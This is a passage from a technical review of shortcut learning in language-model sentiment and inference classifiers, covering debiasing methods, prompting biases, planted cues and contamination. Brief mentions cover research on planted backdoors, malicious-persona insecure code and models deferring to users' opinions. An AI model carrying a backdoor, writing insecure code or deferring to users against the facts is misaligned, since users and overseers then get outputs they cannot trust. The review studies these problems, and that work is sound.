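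The results for product of experts support the same conclusion. Its worst-group score was 65.96% with UNMASK's patterns and 69.34% with the insults. For each of the eight identities, the version with UNMASK's patterns was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that this version had weakened the link between identity and toxicity more. If so, weakening the shortcut lowered the worst-group score because the shortcut had been helping the model catch toxic comments that mention an identity.

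UNMASK's edits give a more direct measure of whether a model uses a pattern. Last-layer retraining reduced the average effect that removing a pattern had on BERT's predictions by 62%, and product of experts reduced it by 52%. This test apparently used the inference data, on which last-layer retraining had made BERT less accurate. If a model's predictions become less confident overall, they will also change less after an edit, so a smaller change isn't enough to show that a method worked.

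### A control on film reviews

BERT had used none of the eight patterns of sentiment words that UNMASK could test on IMDb, so there was no known shortcut to remove. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the methods to those patterns anyway. Accuracy on IMDb was 92.07% with standard training, 91.85% after last-layer retraining and 92.04% with product of experts.

This suggests that the methods do little damage when someone mistakes a genuine sentiment word for a shortcut. LEACE was an exception. It reduced accuracy to 72.22%, presumably because erasing words like "excellent" from the network's vectors also erases much of the model's information about sentiment.

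Retraining the last layer of the same IMDb models also changed their scores on other datasets, even though there was nothing to repair. Accuracy rose from 87.84% to 88.99% on SST-2 and fell from 78.95% to 75.28% on tweets. Both SST-2 percentages are consistent with testing on its 872 development sentences, in which case the gain is ten more sentences classified correctly. These results come from a single training run per method.

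### Masking the suspect words

Wang and colleagues tried a simpler repair on the words that their judges had classed as shortcuts. They masked these words in the training data and trained BERT again, masked them only at test time, or did both. The table shows accuracy on reviews of a different kind from those used in training:

| Training and test data | No masking | Test only | Training only | Both |
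|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 to Kitchen | 87.43 | 87.50 | 87.72 | 87.76 |
| SST-2 to Electronics | 84.30 | 83.96 | 84.13 | 83.74 |
| Kitchen to SST-2 | 71.45 | 71.56 | 72.82 | 72.82 |
| Kitchen to Electronics | 98.22 | 98.07 | 98.60 | 98.62 |
| Electronics to SST-2 | 73.05 | 72.94 | 74.08 | 74.08 |
| Electronics to Kitchen | 98.79 | 98.77 | 98.79 | 98.80 |

Kitchen and Electronics are sets of Amazon product reviews. Wang and colleagues conclude that masking, especially in training, can improve results on new kinds of data. Results improve in five of the six rows when they mask in both training and testing, but the changes are small and have no error bars.

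The largest gain is 1.37 points, for training on Kitchen and testing on SST-2. These scores are also consistent with testing on the 872 development sentences, in which case the model classified 12 more sentences correctly. That is hardly more than the ten sentences that Ravuru and Srivastava gained by "repairing" words that weren't shortcuts.

When the suspect words were masked only at test time, the same trained network classified one more sentence correctly. The other 11 gains came with retraining, but a different random seed alone can change a score by that much. A fair test would train several models with the suspect words masked and several with random words masked.

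After masking, models trained on SST-2 did slightly better on kitchen reviews and slightly worse on electronics reviews. This is weak evidence that "recycled", "sitcom" and the other listed words had caused errors. A stricter test would use reviews whose correct label is the opposite of the one those words are associated with in SST-2.

Wang and colleagues tried a similar method on kitchen reviews, masking shortcut words during training. The new model correctly classified 24% of the test reviews that contained a shortcut word and that the original model had got wrong. But across all the test reviews with shortcut words, accuracy stayed at 99.15%, so the new model must have made about as many new errors as it corrected.

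They also masked gender words in the biographies of surgeons and physicians. Masking them only in training reduced the gap in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, mostly by lowering accuracy for women from 99.5% to 92.4%. Masking them in both training and testing kept overall accuracy almost unchanged, but the gap was still 4.6 points.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires training data from at least two environments, such as different websites or years, in which the strength of the shortcut differs. It searches for a classifier that would be the best choice in every environment. Researchers don't have to identify the cue or the examples that contradict it.

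The usual version, IRMv1, adds a penalty to the loss $R^e$ in each environment $e$:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

$\Phi$ produces the model's scores, and $w$ scales them all by the same factor. The gradient shows whether slightly larger or smaller scores would reduce the loss in that environment. It is zero if the scores are already the right size.

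Suppose an inserted word agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Standard training on the combined data treats the word as 80% reliable and gives it a score of log 4, or 1.39. This score is too large for the first environment and too small for the second, so the gradients are +0.139 and −0.139. They cancel in standard training, but IRM squares them before adding. With λ = 100, using the word lowers the total loss by 0.39 but adds a penalty of 3.8, so the IRM objective is lower when the model ignores the word. A word that is 80% reliable in both environments adds no penalty.

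Early results with real data were discouraging. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2021. Koh and colleagues found that methods meant to remove shortcuts had no consistent advantage over standard training on the WILDS benchmarks. Dranker and colleagues found little benefit on MNLI when they used its genres as environments, and more when they built environments that differed in a known bias.

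Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, found a similar contrast with a related method for pretrained networks. They made one environment from ordinary Wikipedia text and another from text with the gendered words swapped. Their method reduced gender bias even when the swapped text was a tenth the size of the ordinary text, while standard training needed equal amounts of both. With natural sources such as news and film subtitles as environments, DistilBERT's average on GLUE, which includes SST-2, rose only from 72.12 to 72.45.

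### Three origins of a shortcut

Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether IRM's success depends on how a shortcut arises. They created shortcuts in three ways:

- To make a shortcut that depends on the label, they inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text. It matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- For a hidden common cause, they let an unseen variable influence both the label and the inserted word.
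- For selection bias, they inserted nothing. They chose texts so that length or star rating matched the label 70% or 90% of the time.

They then reversed each shortcut in the test data. The tasks were to predict whether Amazon users found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article was about, and whether a film description belonged to a thriller or a romance. The table shows accuracy with standard training and then with IRM:

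| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases but lost 2 to 12 points on data where the shortcut still worked. The experiment was set up in its favour, though. In the tests with label-dependent words, the researchers first made 20% of the training labels wrong, so a model that always predicted the correct label from the text would fit the training data no better than one that used the inserted word. While searching for a good λ, they also tried the news articles without wrong labels, and standard training scored 80.7% on the reversed data, compared with 73.3% for IRM with λ = 100.

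They also chose λ by comparing accuracy on data with the reversed shortcut, which someone using IRM in practice wouldn't have. The paper says that every version of IRM beat standard training in the search for λ, but in its table for that search, standard training is ahead in all 12 settings with a hidden common cause.

To test a correlation from the real world, Grunenwald and colleagues used biographies of people in ten pairs of professions. They again created the environments artificially, choosing training texts so that gender matched the typical gender of the profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. They reversed the link in the test data. IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, the pair that Matton and colleagues also studied, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still no better than guessing.

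All these experiments kept DistilBERT frozen and trained only a final layer. IRM may work less well when training changes the whole network, because a large network can satisfy the penalty on the training data and still use the shortcut on new data.

### Actor names

The closest test to the Spielberg example used ActorCorr, the film reviews in which Grunenwald and colleagues planted actors' names. They added names to 5% of the reviews, using Morgan Freeman's as a sign of a positive review and Adam Sandler's as a sign of a negative one. The names matched the label every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other.

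The table shows accuracy over all versions of the test reviews, then how many points of accuracy the model lost when the name was misleading:

| Training | Overall accuracy | Loss, Freeman in negative reviews | Loss, Sandler in positive reviews | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
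| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 |

The strongest penalty, λ = 100, gave the best average only because the effects of the two names partly offset each other. Sandler's name now made the model more accurate on positive reviews, so it had become a sign of praise, as Freeman's name still was. In absolute value, the average effect of a name was about 10 points at λ = 100 and 6 at λ = 75. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that one penalty couldn't correct both names because pretraining had already given them different associations.

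Eshuijs and colleagues repaired GPT-2 by switching off a few attention heads, which lowered ordinary accuracy less than the stronger IRM penalties did here. The models and the frequency of the names differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. Unlike IRM, their method required knowing which names to look for.

It isn't clear how anyone would apply IRM to SST-2. GLUE's rows contain a text and a label, with no date, critic or publication to define environments. Someone could sort the rows by film genre, but critics may like some genres more than others, so the share of positive texts could differ between environments. Grunenwald and colleagues assume that in sentiment data the label causes the text. They point out that the best predictor then changes with the share of positive texts, so it is a mistake to require one classifier for all environments, as IRM does.

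### Fine-tuned large language models

Inoculation prompting instead describes the shortcut to the model during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested it on Llama 3 8B Instruct with reviews rated from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this link.

During fine-tuning, the researchers used a prompt that instructed the model to rely on the spurious correlation. The model could then fit the ratings by following the instruction, so training had less effect on its behavior when the instruction was absent. At test time, the researchers replaced the instruction with one that discouraged using the correlation. The best of six training prompts recovered most of the accuracy that the model had lost to the correlation, but a prompt chosen in advance might do less well.

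The training data contained no reviews that contradicted the link, so group DRO and last-layer retraining would have had no such examples to weight more heavily, as with AFR in the Shortcut Maze. Inoculation prompting can still work without these examples, but someone has to know the shortcut well enough to describe it. Tags marking the topics in each review also helped the method by making the link easier to learn. The researchers tried a version about food without the tags, in which the link was harder for the model to detect.

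A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the prompt has to describe the unwanted behaviour accurately. In tests with planted backdoors, prompts that described the backdoor more specifically worked better. In tests with insecure code, general and specific descriptions of the unwanted behaviour both worked, but an irrelevant prompt didn't.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to find the unwanted feature without being given a description of it, and to keep the model from learning to rely on it during fine-tuning. Its main example is also insecure code, which a language model wrote while playing a malicious programmer. Every training example combines the coding task with the malicious persona, so standard fine-tuning has no signal for which of the two the model should learn.

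## Experiments on prompted large language models

A large language model can classify reviews by in-context learning, without being fine-tuned on SST-2. The prompt contains a few labelled reviews, one unlabelled review and often an instruction, and the model predicts the missing label. Any shortcut it uses must therefore come from the examples in the prompt or from its earlier training.

### How a prompt becomes a classifier

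Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give a prompt with two examples. "Subpar acting." has the label "Negative" and "Beautiful film." has the label "Positive". The last review is "Amazing.", and the prompt stops where its label should be. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the classifier compares only "Positive" and "Negative":

$$f(x)=\arg\max_{y}\;p_\theta\big(v(y)\mid \text{prompt},\,x\big)$$

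Here $x$ is the new review, $v(y)$ is the word that stands for label $y$, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. Unlike fine-tuning, prompting doesn't change $\theta$, so the same network can classify sentiment with one prompt and topic with another.

Even this short prompt contains spurious correlations. "Film" occurs only in a positive example and "acting" only in a negative one. Any word that occurs in a single example correlates perfectly with a label, and a prompt has too few examples to correct this. A model can disregard "film" only by relying on what it learned about language in training.

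That earlier knowledge can contain spurious correlations too. If most of what people write about Spielberg online is admiring, a model could be more likely to answer "Positive" whenever his name appears in a review, even if the rest of the prompt never mentions him. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research on shortcuts in prompted models.

### Frequent and recent labels

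Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, with prompts made from SST-2. They drew ten sets of four training examples and tried each set in every possible order. With the 2.7-billion-parameter version, reordering the same examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. In a prompt with two reviews, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative one came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

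This happened partly because the model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt or appeared near its end. Position could outweigh frequency. After three positive examples and then a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive.

To measure the bias of a particular prompt, the researchers replaced the test review with "N/A", which expresses no opinion. With the "Subpar acting" prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They corrected for this by dividing each label's probability by the one it gets for the empty input:

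$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{p(y\mid \text{prompt},\,x)}{p(y\mid \text{prompt},\,\text{N/A})}$$

Suppose a review gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". The scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the corrected prediction is negative. In practice, they averaged the probabilities for three empty inputs. The table shows average accuracy on SST-2 over five random sets of examples, with the standard deviation in brackets:

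| Examples in prompt | 2.7B, uncorrected | 2.7B, corrected | 175B, uncorrected | 175B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.2% | 71.4% | 71.6% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 67.3% (7.9) | 79.1% (8.3) | 93.3% (2.8) | 94.7% (1.4) |
| 4 | 59.1% (10.2) | 79.9% (7.8) | 93.6% (3.3) | 94.3% (1.0) |
| 8 | 54.0% (4.3) | 82.0% (5.5) | 95.6% (1.0) | 95.3% (0.7) |

The problem was much smaller in the largest model, at least on SST-2. On a small inference dataset, the same model's accuracy with four examples still had a standard deviation of 19.4 points.

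A preference for one label pushes every review in the same direction, so moving the threshold can largely fix it. With one of the SST-2 prompts, a threshold of 68% instead of 50% would have given an accuracy of 94%, so the model was ranking the reviews well and only the threshold was wrong. A shortcut based on a name, such as Spielberg's, would raise the probability only for reviews that mention him, and the correction for "N/A" would leave it in place.

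Some label preferences came from pretraining. In a task with 14 topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the topics were equally common. The model tended to choose a label more often if its name was more common on the web, with a correlation of 0.67 across the topics.

### Examples with random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones usually hurt performance only a little. A model that learned the task from the examples would be expected to do much worse with random labels. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt, and scored the answers in two ways.

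Most models scored 0 to 5 points lower when the examples in the prompt had random labels. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores more in several set-ups (by 3 to 16 points). Replacing the label words with random English words also lowered them more (by 5 to 16 points) when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly show the model what kind of text and which labels to expect, and that the model learned to match texts with labels in pretraining.

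Random labels are a mild test because, in a task with two labels, about half of them are right by chance. When every label was wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification. On a dataset of financial news, it lost nearly 14 points with random labels alone. The two largest models were tested on only six datasets.

A planted cue in a prompt's examples gives the model a second possible rule for labeling texts, because the cue predicts every label in the prompt as well as the sentiment does. Random labels provide no such rule, so experiments with them don't show whether a spurious correlation would be harmless, as it would be if models ignored the pairing of texts and labels.

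### Cues planted in the examples

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested such cues on SST-2 and other datasets. They put four labelled reviews in the prompt and added a word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of those with one particular label. They then built an anti-test set by adding the same cue to test reviews with the other label. (The paper gives the word as "water" in one place and "movie" in another.)

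For each dataset, they averaged the results of the ten prompts that did best on validation data. These are the results for SST-2:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Fall with the word, in points | Fall with the sentence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, base | 50.2% | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-2, large | 63.3% | 51.1 | 48.1 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 90.1% | 5.8 | 21.8 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 86.1% | 0.8 | 27.4 |
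| OPT, 6.7 billion | 93.5% | 8.5 | 23.6 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 96.0% | 20.6 | 33.7 |

Two control tests support the view that the models used the cue. Accuracy changed by at most about 6 points when the cue was only in the prompt, and by less than 4 when it was only in the test reviews. The large falls appeared only when the cue was in both.

Tang and colleagues also conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts. This is the paper's best-known claim, but its results only partly support it. The base version of GPT-2 was already near chance, so it had little accuracy to lose. Among the OPT models, the drop in accuracy with the sentence shortcut was nearly the same from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters, and only the largest model stood out. On a set of product reviews, the trend was reversed, with accuracy falling by 49.8 points for the smallest OPT model and 34.6 for the largest.

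They report the same trend for extracting information from a sentence, but the table doesn't show it. In the task of finding a film director's name, a planted word lowered the smallest OPT model's score by 15.6 points and the largest model's by 6.6.

The cue did the most damage at the end of a review and the least at random positions. In a prompt with eight examples, planting it in only one caused a larger drop in performance than planting it in four. Copying may explain much of this. If "This is a shortcut." comes just before "Positive" in an example and also ends the test review, repeating the pattern produces "Positive" again. There is less of a pattern to copy when the cue is a name in the middle of a review. But style also worked as a cue when examples were rewritten to sound like Shakespeare or the Bible, even though the exact words wouldn't repeat.

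### Two rules that fit the same examples

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), Si, Friedman and colleagues used natural features instead of inserted ones. In one prompt, every example labelled 1 was a positive film review and every example labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The label could mean either sentiment or topic, so the model's label for a positive restaurant review shows which rule it follows.

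They built such prompts from IMDb and Yelp reviews, with 16 examples each, and tested them on 1,200 reviews for which the two rules disagree. The models were the original GPT-3, called "davinci", and "text-davinci-002", a later version trained to follow instructions. This is how often each one followed sentiment:

| Competing feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclamation mark or full stop at the end | 98.3% | 99.1% |
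| Length | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| The word "food" or "nice" | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Words in capital letters | 92.0% | 98.4% |
| Film or restaurant review | 56.1% | 92.4% |

Neither label word mentioned sentiment, and nothing in the prompt favoured it, so the preference for sentiment must come from earlier training. Text-davinci-002 still followed sentiment 98.0% of the time even after the researchers replaced half of the examples with ones whose label matched the punctuation and contradicted the sentiment.

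The original GPT-3, however, followed topic almost as often as sentiment. The newer model usually preferred sentiment, but when instructed to identify the review's source, it followed sentiment only 1.1% of the time. This suggests that, for film reviews, a link between genre and label in the examples is a more serious risk than one between punctuation and label.

The preference for the intended task didn't extend to every dataset. On MNLI, the original GPT-3 followed the correct inference label only 31.9% of the time and otherwise used features such as word overlap or the genre of the text. For text-davinci-002, the figure was 66.1%. Si and colleagues suggest that its extra training might have included similar tasks.

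GPT-3 almost ignored punctuation and length, even though it is more than ten times the size of the largest OPT model that Tang and colleagues tested. These results don't fit a simple rule that larger models rely more on shortcuts. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they also used different cues and numbers of examples.

### Concepts in fine-tuned and prompted models

A model might associate a label with a concept, such as food, rather than with a single word. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that built the Shortcut Maze, compared this kind of shortcut in fine-tuned and prompted models in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*. They had ChatGPT mark which reviews mention concepts such as music, food or colour. On reviews that people had already marked for "service", ChatGPT's annotations matched theirs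 90.4% of the time.

For two labels, their measure of bias is

$$\text{Bias}=\big(a_{+}^{\,c}-a_{+}^{\,\text{no }c}\big)-\big(a_{-}^{\,c}-a_{-}^{\,\text{no }c}\big)$$

where $a_{+}^{\,c}$ is the accuracy on positive reviews that mention the concept, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Suppose a model gets 96% of positive reviews right when they mention music and 90% when they don't, and 84% and 90% of negative ones. The bias is 6 − (−6) = 12 points. With equally many positive and negative reviews, accuracy is 90% whether or not they mention music, so overall accuracy would hide the bias.

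They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the original data and on a biased version in which all reviews that mention the concept had the more common kind of label. They also gave GPT-3.5 prompts with eight examples. In the biased prompts, the four examples with the concept had one label and the four without it had the other. These are some of the results, in points:

| Concept | DistilBERT, original data | DistilBERT, biased data | GPT-3.5, balanced prompt | GPT-3.5, biased prompt |
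|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, in shoe reviews | 1.4 | 15.0 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Style, in shoe reviews | 11.6 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 12.6 |
| Music, in film reviews | 12.1 | 8.3 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Food, in restaurant reviews | −0.7 | 14.9 | 0.7 | 3.2 |

Biased training data lowered accuracy far more than biased prompts did. On reviews that mention the concept, average accuracy fell from 79.4% to 74.3% with fine-tuning and from 76.8% to 76.4% with prompting. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a few examples are not enough to create a strong shortcut. This isn't always true, since the OPT models learned the shortcut "This is a shortcut." from four examples.

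The evidence that biased prompts had any effect is weak. The paper says that the bias for "service" in Yelp reviews turned negative, as expected, but its table shows a change from 0.39 to 0.92. The text and the table also give different labels for "service" in the examples. Seven of the 12 concepts changed in the expected direction if the text is right, or nine if the table is right, and chance alone would give about six.

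Some bias remained with balanced prompts, and the researchers attribute it to the language model. But for style, DistilBERT and GPT-3.5 had the same bias of 11.6 points, although they learned the task in different ways. This could be because positive reviews that mention style are easy for any model to classify. The measure compares different reviews, so it can't separate a shortcut from a difference in difficulty. A better test would compare each review with and without an added sentence about style.

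The concept shortcuts in DistilBERT depended on more than a few words. For eight concepts, the average bias was 4.9 points on the original data. Masking the ten words most closely linked to each concept lowered it only to about 4.4, while adding reviews that ChatGPT had rewritten to balance the labels lowered it to 2.7.

### Newer models

The language models in these prompting experiments date from 2019 to 2023, so their error rates aren't reliable estimates for 2026 models. Two newer studies concern related problems, but neither repeats the experiments above, since both examine correlations in training data rather than in the prompt.

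*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined the data that developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. It compared versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. In that data, the phrase "Write a Python function" appeared with answers that contain only code, and fictional characters in maths questions appeared with a particular solution format. All three versions learned correlations of this kind. The smallest was the most consistently affected, but there was no obvious pattern by size. The study didn't test cues planted in a prompt, but its results don't support the idea that shortcuts generally get worse as models get larger.

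*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on links between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area. It calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because outsiders can't confirm that these models were trained on the suspected dataset. It didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

### Contamination

A language model may have seen the test sentences during training, a problem researchers call contamination. SST-2 has been public since 2013, and the original treebank includes the test labels. The sentences are older than the dataset, and Rotten Tomatoes shows them next to a "fresh" or "rotten" mark. A model could therefore have seen a review with its verdict even if its developers had removed every copy of the dataset.

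Contamination can inflate a score, though not by much when the model is already accurate. Suppose a model recalls the labels of 20% of the test sentences and is 90% accurate on the rest. Its score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 92%, which is two points too high. Recent models often differ by less than that on SST-2.

Memorization could have a more serious effect on tests for shortcuts. If a model has memorized that a negative review of a Spielberg film was negative, it will classify that review correctly even if his name usually pushes its predictions toward positive. The shortcut would then appear only on reviews that weren't in its training data.

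None of the prompting experiments above measures contamination. The results of Zhao and colleagues are weak evidence that the smallest GPT-3 wasn't just reproducing memorised labels, because its accuracy could drop to near chance when the same examples appeared in a different order. This isn't much evidence about the larger version, which had more capacity to memorise. Min and colleagues' finding that models learn to match texts and labels in pretraining isn't evidence of contamination, because a model can learn what praise looks like from reviews outside SST-2.

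One possible test for memorization uses excerpts that sound negative although the reviewer's verdict was "fresh", such as the one about the Communion wafer. If a model often predicted the reviewer's verdict without being shown it, and did so less often on comparable new reviews, memorization would be the likely reason. Testing for recall of the treebank's own labels would require a different method, such as comparing the model's scores on SST-2 with its scores on similar reviews published after its training ended.

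### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Prompting experiments can show which rule a model tends to use before any fine-tuning on the task. Researchers can also change one example in the prompt, or the order of the examples, and rerun the same network. With fine-tuning, each change requires a new training run, and a different random seed alone can alter the result.

A prompt can't reproduce the correlations in a dataset like SST-2. The actors' names that misled GPT-2 after fine-tuning each occurred in 0.3% of the training reviews. A prompt with 16 examples either leaves a name out or includes it in at least 6% of the examples. To show that reviews with a certain name are positive nine times out of ten, the prompt would need ten examples containing that name. Testing whether SST-2's 67,349 rows teach a model to rely on "spielberg" therefore requires fine-tuning.

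Researchers who test a model only after fine-tuning can mistake a behavior it already had for one it learned during fine-tuning. Matton and colleagues avoided this mistake in their experiment on deference to users' opinions by also testing the models before fine-tuning.
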